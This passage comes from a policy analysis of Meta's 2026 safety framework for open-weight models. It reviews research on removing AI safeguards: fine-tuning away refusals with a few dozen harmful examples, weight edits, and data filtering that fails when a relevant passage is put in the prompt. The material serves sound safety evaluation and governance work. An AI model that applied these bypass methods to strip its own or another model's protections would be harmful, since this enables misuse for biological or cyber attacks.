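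The exception is the promise to keep mitigations in place. In its 2026 framework Meta wrote that once a model reaches an operational threshold, "mitigations would be required throughout the model lifecycle". If that lifecycle includes copies on other people's computers, Meta cannot keep the promise for an open model above the threshold. Meta also wrote that a lightly fine-tuned model remains subject to at least equivalent mitigations, but it did not specify who does the fine-tuning, so the same problem arises if outsiders' modifications count. Meta probably meant only its own modifications, since it defines frontier AI as models that it is developing for deployment. An outsider trying to establish a breach would have to answer that argument.

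Two of the five common promises, monitoring and incident response, appear in Meta's texts in some form. The texts contain no promise of bans, even for hosted models, although the 2026 framework mentions identity controls and abuse monitoring as measures Meta can consider when it reassesses a model capable of hacking.

### Rules for opening a model's weights

In the 2026 framework, Meta promises more demanding testing for a model whose weights it may publish. It will first train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it. An ordinary test might find that a model knows little about breaking into networks, but a criminal group could download the model and train it on past attacks. The same rule applies to a hosted model if customers will be able to fine-tune it.

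Meta described its hacking tests in some detail. They begin with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, its risk is moderate or lower and Meta can stop testing. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates the risk high and holds back the release while it runs harder tests, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off any alarms. One complete success of that kind would be enough for a high rating. For open-weight releases, Meta repeats the tests on fine-tuned versions of the model.

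Meta also describes a harder test for the safeguards on open-weight models. For a closed model, it considers attackers who can only send prompts, but for open weights it "would additionally consider" attackers who can continue the training. This is the right adversary to consider, and the 2025 framework did not name it. But Meta did not specify how much computing power, data or time these attackers have, and whether a safeguard holds depends heavily on all three.

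Under these rules, Meta may be able to host a model whose weights it cannot release. Identity checks, rate limits and abuse monitoring might lower a hosted model's risk from high to moderate, but an assessment for open release would have to exclude them. Muse Wonder may be such a model, since its chemical and biological risk before safeguards is possibly high.

Meta also committed to publishing a preparedness report "in a timely manner" for each frontier release, closed or open. The report describes the model's risks, tests and mitigations. Meta will update it promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment, and gives releasing a closed model openly as an example. A report should also include evidence of risks that Meta saw in earlier deployments. If customers have already used a model through Meta's service, its report should therefore include what Meta noticed while it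 could still monitor their use.

### The BioTIER criterion

The most concrete safeguard figures in the 2026 framework concern BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that measures whether a model refuses questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or responds safely at least 80% of the time in normal use, and 40% of the time against a typical set of adversarial attacks. Models rated "moderate or lower" are exempt, so a model too weak to help with a weapon need not meet this criterion.

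In a set of 100 dangerous questions, a model could therefore pass with up to 20 unsafe answers when not under attack and up to 60 when under attack. Meta says it may hold more capable models to a stricter standard. It also treats refusals as one part of a larger judgement, so passing this test would not by itself justify a release.

The 40% figure is ambiguous. Meta requires it "against all adversarial attacks" in the set, which could mean that each attack, on its own, must leave at least 40 questions refused. Suppose one attack defeats the refusals on questions 1 to 60 and another defeats them on questions 41 to 100. Each leaves 40 refusals, so the model passes, but someone who tries both attacks gets an answer to every question. On a stricter reading, at least 40 questions must withstand every attack in the set, and none do here, so the model would fail.

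Retraining makes the figure even harder to interpret. A published model might refuse 85% of the questions in normal use and 50% under attack. If somebody then trains it to comply and the refusal rate falls to 5%, Meta's figures are still correct for the files it published, but they don't describe the retrained model.

Meta could count retraining as one of the attacks, which would fit its own rule about adversaries for open weights. The model would then have to refuse 40% of the questions after someone had trained it to comply. Casper and colleagues conclude that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, which suggests that no current model would pass against a sufficiently determined attacker. The result would depend on how long Meta let the attack run. If Meta left retraining out, the criterion would measure protection against people who use the model as released.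 That protection is worth having, but it does not address the attacker Meta said it would consider.

Relying on what the model cannot do is safer. If a model would pose no more than a moderate risk even after Meta has trained it in the dangerous subject, its refusal rate matters much less. Meta made roughly this argument for Muse Glimmer. Relying on it would restrict open release to less capable models.

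### Monitoring as future work

In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced the new framework and described how the company monitors Muse Spark in use. Because no test is exhaustive, automated systems check live traffic for unexpected problems so that staff can deal with them quickly. The post also says the framework's standards apply to open, API and closed models, but live-traffic checks cannot reach downloaded copies.

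Both frameworks end with a list of research areas. In 2025 Meta listed better methods for "post-release monitoring of open source AI models", which plainly acknowledged the gap. In 2026 it changed this to "post-deployment monitoring of models". The wider phrase still covers open models, but readers can no longer tell whether Meta is working on the harder problem of monitoring them.

Elsewhere in the 2026 framework, Meta says it will keep monitoring how well its chemical and biological safeguards work after deployment. To monitor them in downloaded copies, it would need some of the methods it lists as research still to do. It can test its own copy against newly discovered attacks and examine derivatives that people publish, which might count as monitoring on a generous reading. A promise to do research is easier to keep, because Meta only has to do some work on the problem, even if it doesn't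 solve it.

### Reports for the open models

Meta has published reports on hosted models under the new framework. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found acceptable residual risk in all three risk areas, but only for the model's deployment within Meta AI, the company's assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed a version in which several AI agents work together on an answer, and concluded that its risk ratings were the same as Muse Spark's. Neither finding applies to a model whose weights anyone can download.

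Muse Glimmer was the first model Meta released with open weights after adopting the framework. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, says that Glimmer is not frontier AI under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. If so, the framework did not require a preparedness report. Meta still assessed the model "as a matter of prudence". It gave the results in a short section of the card and referred readers to the Muse Spark report for its methods.

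Glimmer almost certainly falls below the computing threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, so it would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, far more than developers normally report using. The capability test is less clear-cut. The test under the framework is whether a model is likely to be more capable in any one of the risk areas, and a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger in one area. Meta's reason would be more convincing if Meta compared Glimmer with Muse Spark in each area. Still, a small model distilled from a larger one will usually be weaker in every area, and there is no sign that Meta misclassified Glimmer.

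Meta rated Glimmer moderate or lower in all three areas. For hacking and loss of control, it inferred the rating from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same rating. For chemistry and biology, it ran tests. On six benchmarks, Glimmer scored roughly in line with two other open-weight models of its size, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and below the larger Kimi K3 on all six. The gap with Kimi K3 was sometimes small. On a test of laboratory protocols, for example, Glimmer scored 80.2% and Kimi K3 scored 81.9%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because people could already download more capable models.

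The card gives no results for Glimmer after training in dangerous skills or after an attempt to retrain away its refusals. Meta would have had to examine both for a frontier model that it was considering for open release, but it placed Glimmer outside that definition, so the tests were not required. That may be reasonable for a model of this size, but ordinary people can run and modify Glimmer. Hugging Face showed 136,783 downloads in a month for the compressed version alone.

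Muse Spark Open is the more important case because it is far larger and Meta had already offered nearly the same model as a hosted service. Its release matches the framework's example of opening a closed model almost exactly. Meta released the weights on 15 October 2026, before publishing the full evaluation report. It pointed to detailed results in the model card and said the full report would be "available soon".

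This may not be a breach. The 2026 framework sets no deadline beyond "timely" for new reports and "promptly" for updates, and Meta could reasonably say that a report a few weeks later satisfies both. The announcement also cites a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, a title that does not appear in the April document. If Meta had revised its rules by October, its obligations would depend on the revised text.

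The order still matters because if outside scientists read the late report and find that Meta underestimated the biological risk, people will already have copied the files.

In Glimmer's card, Meta inferred two of the ratings from Muse Spark 1.0, but not the chemical and biological one. Muse Spark may have had a higher chemical and biological rating before safeguards, or Meta may have wanted direct evidence on the most sensitive subject. If the rating was higher, Meta would need to explain in the full report on Muse Spark Open why the risk was acceptable without Meta's filters.

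### Openness as a form of accountability

Meta answers such doubts partly by saying that outsiders need not take its word. It argues that sharing weights shows people how a model works and lets the wider community inspect it and assess its capabilities independently. This is a strong argument for promises about testing. A laboratory with the weights of Muse Spark Open can measure the model's refusals on the same files that Meta published, attack the model in ways that a host would block, and retrain it to see how far its abilities go. Meta cannot quietly alter those files during the study. Researchers working through an API have none of these advantages.

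But outsiders cannot check everything the promises cover. They cannot tell from the weights what rating Meta gave the model before mitigation, or whether anyone at Meta objected to the release. A bad result would not necessarily prove a breach, either. If researchers retrained a Meta model and found abilities that Meta's tests had missed, Meta could reply that it promised only to "attempt" to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

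Zuckerberg makes a broader case in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he treats a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Someone who accepts this may see losing control over downloaded copies as an acceptable drawback, or even as the purpose of releasing weights. Though his argument supports release, it gives no reason to think that Meta can monitor the weights afterwards.

Meta has also weakened its commitment to openness. In 2025 it wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly, in line with the framework's processes. The corresponding passage in 2026 mentions the benefits of sharing weights but no longer states that intention.

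The wording of these texts arguably commits Meta to little. Meta will report in certain circumstances "as appropriate", the BioTIER figures are illustrative, and the numerical limits for loss of control are subject to revision. For critical-risk models, Meta will protect the weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The Chief AI Officer, who oversees the whole process, can also approve a model for deployment. Some of this flexibility is sensible, since tests go out of date quickly and a rigid rule might tie Meta to a useless test. But with so many qualifications, an outsider can find few sentences that Meta could clearly violate.

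Meta can also rewrite its commitments. In the 2026 framework, it promised to justify future updates in the change log. The log for the 2026 version records that "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", but gives no reason. In the accompanying public post, Meta called the new framework more rigorous and did not mention that change. This falls short of the Seoul signatories' agreement to publish their reasons as well as their changes.

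The criteria may soon change again. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 that Meta's board was adopting a governance structure that would let it define AI safety criteria. In the April framework, the board had only general oversight of product and regulatory compliance. Executives under commercial pressure could find the board's criteria harder to relax, but outsiders could hold Meta to those criteria only if the board published them.

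## Experiments on safeguards that must survive fine-tuning

A developer that publishes weights cannot stop other people from fine-tuning them, but it could promise that the model's safeguards will survive. Researchers test whether safeguards survive by training a model further until it complies with dangerous requests or regains dangerous knowledge, and recording how much training that took. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing that a safeguard inside the model withstands. Researchers often count it in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.

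Tests that only send prompts to the model would miss this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) argues that such tests cannot fully evaluate the realistic risks of open-weight models. Such tests show some of the bad behaviour a model is capable of, but its worst behaviour may be worse than what they show.

### Early claims of tamper resistance

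In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could make models comply with dangerous requests, and that even harmless training data could weaken their refusals, as Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues recount in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand rigorous attacks, which its developers ran themselves. They tested it on refusals and on restricting knowledge about weapons, and concluded that progress was tractable.

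According to Dombrowski and colleagues, a later 2024 study by Qi and others found that small changes in the attack settings could remove supposedly tamper-resistant safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that both this study and Che's found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning. It also reports that TAR made models less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects.

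TAR was not unusual in this. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), citing the review by Casper and colleagues, notes that papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside attackers defeat the best defences in several hundred. People who design a defence naturally test it against the attacks they had in mind. Even a defence that did withstand thousands of steps would be less reassuring than it sounds, because Casper and colleagues estimate that running that many may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

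### What refusals conceal

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much more dangerous a model becomes when somebody removes its refusals. They tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In their main attack, they fine-tuned each model on just 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

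The researchers measured the model's willingness to help by counting how many of 283 questions about biological weapons it answered instead of refusing. They measured its knowledge with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of harmless questions related to dangerous subjects. They multiplied the two scores to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between the estimates before and after the attack.

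Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped versions complied with up to 95%. The models' knowledge hardly changed, as one would expect if refusal training affects whether a model answers but doesn't remove what it has learned. Accuracy on the biology test rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

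Suppose a model gets 85% of the knowledge questions right and answers 4% of the dangerous ones. Its score is 0.85 × 0.04, or about 0.03. If fine-tuning raises its compliance to 95%, the score becomes 0.81. A smaller model with 55% accuracy would reach 0.52 at the same compliance. In the experiments, scores with the refusals intact stayed roughly flat as the models grew, because larger models knew more but also refused more of the dangerous questions. The gap between scores before and after fine-tuning therefore widened with size in both families, and a developer that tested only the version it planned to release would not have noticed.

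The product is a rough estimate, since a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in the test. The knowledge score also overstates what small models know. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology test, so a model that scores 55% may know very little. If so, these figures understate how fast the real gap grows with model size.

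Fine-tuning typically made the stripped models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though the loss was smaller in larger models. But another attack, which edits the weights without any training and needs less compute, made the models compliant while leaving the quality of their answers almost unchanged.

Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at what developers had disclosed by mid-2025. Meta reported evaluating its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but published neither the methods nor the results. As far as the researchers knew, Meta had tested the models only with their safeguards on.

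### Defences built to resist tampering

The Llama and Qwen models had ordinary safety training that was not designed to withstand fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested whether purpose-built defences do better. They used 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that defence researchers had hardened and published. They tried nine kinds of tampering on the 21 models, searching through 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model.

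They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates an answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack could count even if it damaged the model so badly that its answers would be little help to a criminal, though it may agree to anything. When the researchers dropped the condition, one attack cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%.

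Each of the 21 models was vulnerable to at least one attack that raised its harmfulness above 0.74 while leaving its general ability largely intact. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did best among the hardened versions, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it had already reduced the model's general ability score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability, so TAR's partial success is of little practical use.

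Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and training data that was 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records without noticing some bad material among them. Such accidents are a concern because the study found that even harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

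The study's main limitation is the size of its models. In preliminary tests on larger models, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after the researchers trained them on 64 harmful examples. These results show no sign that larger models resist such training better, but the largest open-weight models of 2026 have roughly ten times as many parameters as that Llama model. The study also covered only refusal-based defences.

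*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later found that defences designed to withstand fine-tuning can also fail against simple attacks that involve no training.

### Filtering the training data

If refusals only hide knowledge, a developer might try to remove it instead. Unlearning methods attempt this after the main training, but Tse and colleagues report that they have tended to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. Researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Since such examples could not teach the model the recovered knowledge, it was evidently still there.

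Unlike refusal training, filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. A few dozen examples can be enough to change the model's behaviour and undo refusal training. An attacker who wants to undo filtering has to teach the model the missing subject, which requires good teaching material and much more training.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested data filtering by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents so that ordinary biology could be kept. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9%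 of documents. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with two modified versions of the WMDP biology test, after removing questions that models could answer from the choices alone. They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best comparison defences added after training. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a figure of over ten times, but this is not separate confirmation because it comes from the same study, in which the institute took part.

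The protection this offers depends on which resources an attacker lacks. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost less than $140 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. Its 305 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain only relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted to teach a model to help with a real weapon would need actual dangerous material and enough expertise to select it. This is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur. It is a much smaller one for a state laboratory that already has both, but such a laboratory also needs the model's help less.

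The experiment has limits. The researchers stopped when the unfiltered model got about half of the standard biology questions right, so they did not test a highly capable model. None of the models had the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The researchers also acknowledge that a stronger attack might have succeeded sooner.

Two 2026 studies extend the result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This method gave a better trade-off between removing dangerous abilities and keeping useful ones, withstood adversarial fine-tuning, and worked better as models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covered models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data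 made the models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was again larger in larger models.

This trend is the opposite of the one for refusals, where the safety gap widens with model size. It may not continue, though. According to the token-filtering study, a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. The study's largest models had about 7 billion parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open.

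### Where filtering fails

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking, which is extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

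| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text related to biological threats | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Knowledge did not return | Failed quickly |
| Relevant passage in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning plus a passage in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

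The two defences combined held up better than either alone against several attacks, but they still failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage can read it, so a model that repeats it adds little. That is a fair reply for single facts, but a weaker one for an AI agent that searches the web by itself, collects scattered papers and helps a novice understand them. The test used questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary, so it gives little evidence of how well a filtered model would do this harder work.

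Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a readiness to help with crimes does not depend on any particular source. If they are right, a developer could use filtering to remove much of a model's knowledge of virology, but not its willingness to help with crimes.

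Filtering probably won't work well for hacking either, because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Thinking Machines sees promise in filtering for biology because so much of the subject consists of specific findings. But it warns that a capable model may work out what the filter removed, and that there may be no clean line between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge.

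Some biology models may retain abilities that data filtering was meant to remove. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Without any fine-tuning, the researchers could use its internal representations to predict the effects of mutations and the virulence of viruses about as well as with a model trained on unfiltered data. The later protein study doesn't settle whether filtering removes these abilities, because a model can become worse at predicting viral proteins while still holding information that a skilled user can extract.

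Mildly filtering training data may do very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets by about half and also filtered out hazardous material. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model without that reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reduction, but halving the documents on a subject unsurprisingly leaves most of the facts in place.

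### Testing the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's safeguards and tried to find out how dangerous it would then be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which covered the larger version of the model, gpt-oss-120b.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. It played this attacker using its own best training methods. It first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. It then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

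The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. OpenAI compared it with o3, a hosted model that it had rated below its "High" danger threshold. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight competitor. The retrained gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

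Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges raised its scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of it. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, none of the models succeeded without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the extra hacking training did not fix, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches.

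These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, though the company acknowledged that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models.

The study is much more informative than a refusal rate because its conclusion doesn't depend on the safeguards, but it is still an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they gave the model only basic tools, and that an attacker might gain more by teaching it the documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also tested a near-final version rather than the exact files OpenAI released. Their comparison with competing open-weight models was cautious, because they did not give those models the same malicious training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it probably was.

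OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model. Outsiders have the weights and can repeat part of the work, but few have OpenAI's training methods or millions of dollars to spend. OpenAI sensibly kept the maliciously trained versions private, but this means nobody else can examine them.

The result also became outdated quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months. Being weaker than o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but that comparison can't show whether a model such as GLM-5.3, which has much stronger hacking skills, is safe to publish. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold, and that continuing to release models safely would probably require new methods, including ways to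 prevent harmful fine-tuning. The experiments on tamper resistance show that developers still don't have those methods.

### Evaluation in proportion to openness

Few developers have reported tests like OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since reported its study of Inkling, concluding that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release. Its announcement omits the scores and the amount of training, so readers cannot judge how hard the company tried.

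Developers mostly evaluate open-weight models with methods designed for hosted ones, and these methods overlook the particular risks of release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue for "proportional evaluation" instead, meaning tests that reflect those extra risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of the approaches they label PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

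The experiments support the central argument. A test that only sends prompts may be adequate for a hosted model without a fine-tuning service, because its users can only send prompts. For open weights, the same test measures a safeguard that anyone can remove with a few dozen examples. The count of 37 families is harder to interpret, since some open-weight models are too weak to help much with a weapon even after retraining, and a small developer could not afford to test an attack costing millions. It would be reasonable to ask less of a tiny model's developer than of Meta or Z.ai. But weak models alone cannot explain why most families met none of the approaches.

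A developer can keep a promise to test the worst case, just as it can keep other promises about work done before release. Outsiders can check whether it published the results, how large an attack it assumed, and, with enough money, whether a similar attack produces similar results. The promise doesn't guarantee safety, because the developer could run a weak attack. It could also publish the weights despite alarming results, unless it had also promised to withhold a model that failed.

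No developer can yet honestly promise that its safeguards will hold against anyone who downloads the model. Every refusal-based defence in TamperBench failed, and filtering, the best alternative so far, failed when attackers combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt. These are laboratory results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards as a key gap in the evidence. Real attackers may be less skilled than researchers, but they can download models whose safeguards others have already removed.

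A developer could make the narrower promise that its model will stay below a certain score on a named biology test after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a specified kind of data. The developer could check this before release, and an independent laboratory could repeat the test on the published weights to see whether the claim holds. Meta's promise to test its safeguards against retraining includes no such figure.

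## Whether licence terms hold once models are copied and modified

Because people who download a model can train away its refusals, developers also rely on legal terms. For open weights, the licence and its acceptable use policy replace the account bans and fine-tuning limits that a host would apply. These terms are weaker than a ban, which stops a user's next request, because they only give the developer grounds to object to misuse it finds out about.

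### How the Llama licence works

Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), people accept the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. The second route matters because many people get Llama from someone other than Meta and never see the button.

The licence lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free if they obey the law and Meta's acceptable use policy. The policy forbids military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure, among many other uses. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage Burlington's grid. Meta prohibits this even if the company holds a government certificate for such work. Researchers, government agencies and others can ask for an exception, which Meta considers case by case.

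If a user breaks any term, Meta "may terminate" the agreement, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it.

The licence also covers derivatives. Anyone who distributes one must include a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". If they used Llama or its outputs to train another model, that model's name must begin with "Llama". These rules would make derivatives easy to find if everyone followed them. However, people own the modifications they make, and the deletion clause mentions only Meta's materials "and any portion thereof". Meta would presumably argue that the clause covers a fine-tuned Llama because it still contains a portion of the original.

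The terms have been stable. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same clauses on acceptance, derivatives and termination. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in its *Change record* (2026) that Meta's edit to the Llama licence on 13 August 2026 changed only web addresses.

### Muse Glimmer and the Apache licence

Three days before that edit, Meta had released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no list of harmful uses.

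| | Llama 4 licence | Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | By clicking, or by using or distributing the model | No click needed; permission comes with the files |
| Forbidden uses | Listed in the acceptable use policy | None |
| Large companies | Need a separate licence above 700 million monthly users | No limit |
| Termination | Meta may terminate for any breach; the user must delete the model | No right to terminate over a harmful use |
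| Derivatives | The Llama licence must accompany them | The Apache licence and notices must accompany them, but people may add different terms for their own changes |

Meta's model card for Glimmer lists two kinds of use as out of scope: anything illegal and anything the Apache licence prohibits. The second adds almost nothing, because Apache sets conditions on how people redistribute the model, not on what they use it for. Using Glimmer for fraud may be a crime, for example, but it doesn't breach the licence. The card also refers to a usage policy, but that reference probably doesn't bind anyone, since the Apache licence already gives people permission to use the model without it.

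Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict fine-tuning either. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) announced fine-tuning tools on the day of release, and a single data-centre chip is enough for the lighter methods.

A company that hosts Glimmer can still impose its own terms. NVIDIA (2026) offers a trial version under its own service terms and model agreement, while noting that the base model is under the Apache licence. NVIDIA's terms bind its customers, but not someone who downloads the files from Meta's page.

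There is a reasonable case for Meta's choice of Apache 2.0, which the Japanese research group LLM-jp also made for its latest models. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, so restrictions can burden responsible users without preventing misuse. In the Burlington example, a careful electric company would obey the ban but a saboteur would not. Restrictions can still help, though, because many harmful uses come from ordinary businesses whose lawyers read licences. Forbidding a use also gives a platform a clear reason to act against an uploader. Meta apparently still sees some value in such terms, since it attached an acceptable use policy to the larger Muse Spark Open two months later.

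### How quickly restrictions disappear

A licence term that must accompany every derivative is useful only if people pass it on. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often they do. They collected the records of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models descended from which.

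To do this, they read the field where uploaders can name the base model, searched the model cards for phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and looked for name endings that indicate a compressed version. This produced 1,033,781 links between models. In a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of the parent models they identified matched those GPT-5 found on the same pages, and they missed about 6% of those GPT-5 found.

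The researchers then used software to identify licences that restrict harmful uses. It searched each repository's licence file for prohibitions near words for particular harms, such as surveillance or malware. If there was no licence file, it searched the standard text of the licence named on the page. The researchers checked the software against 200 licences that a person and a language model had labelled. It found 91% of the restrictive licences, and 96% of the licences it flagged were restrictive.

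Xu and colleagues then traced the descendants of the 1,916 models that carried such restrictions and had no parent model. They followed up to ten successive modifications, such as fine-tuning a model, compressing it or merging it with another, and found 133,812 descendants.

Visible restrictions on harmful use had a half-life of 1.31 steps. On the fitted curve, about 59% of descendants still show a restriction on their page after one step and 35% after two. After three steps, such as one person fine-tuning a model for medical notes, a second merging the result with another model and a third compressing it for laptops, the figure is about 20%. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all lost a substantial share of these restrictions.

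Many uploaders leave the licence field empty rather than replacing the notice. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how often an outsider could tell from public evidence whether restrictions apply. This was possible for 38% of models after one step, 26% after six and 9% after seven, though the figure was above half at some steps between one and six. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because it is the first point at which no more than a fifth of models pass this test.

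The name makes the situation sound better than it is. Most direct derivatives already fail the test, and in the researchers' sensitivity analysis the horizon is only one step if the cut-off is two fifths instead of one fifth. The exact number of steps is therefore not very meaningful, and the rapid early loss is the more important finding.

A model can also pass the test and still breach its licence. Xu and colleagues counted a permissive label as inconsistent only if an ancestor had an OpenRAIL licence, one of a family of licences with use restrictions that carry over to derivatives. If someone relabelled a Llama derivative as Apache, they could have counted its status as clear, even though Meta requires the Llama licence to accompany it. The study shows how often the notice disappears, but it does not measure how often people breach Meta's terms.

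Merging creates a further problem, because a merged model can have both restricted and unrestricted parents. When it did, 6.6% of the merged models ended up with a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with readable licences were restricted. The difference is small, and the researchers could not rule out that the age of the models explains part of it.

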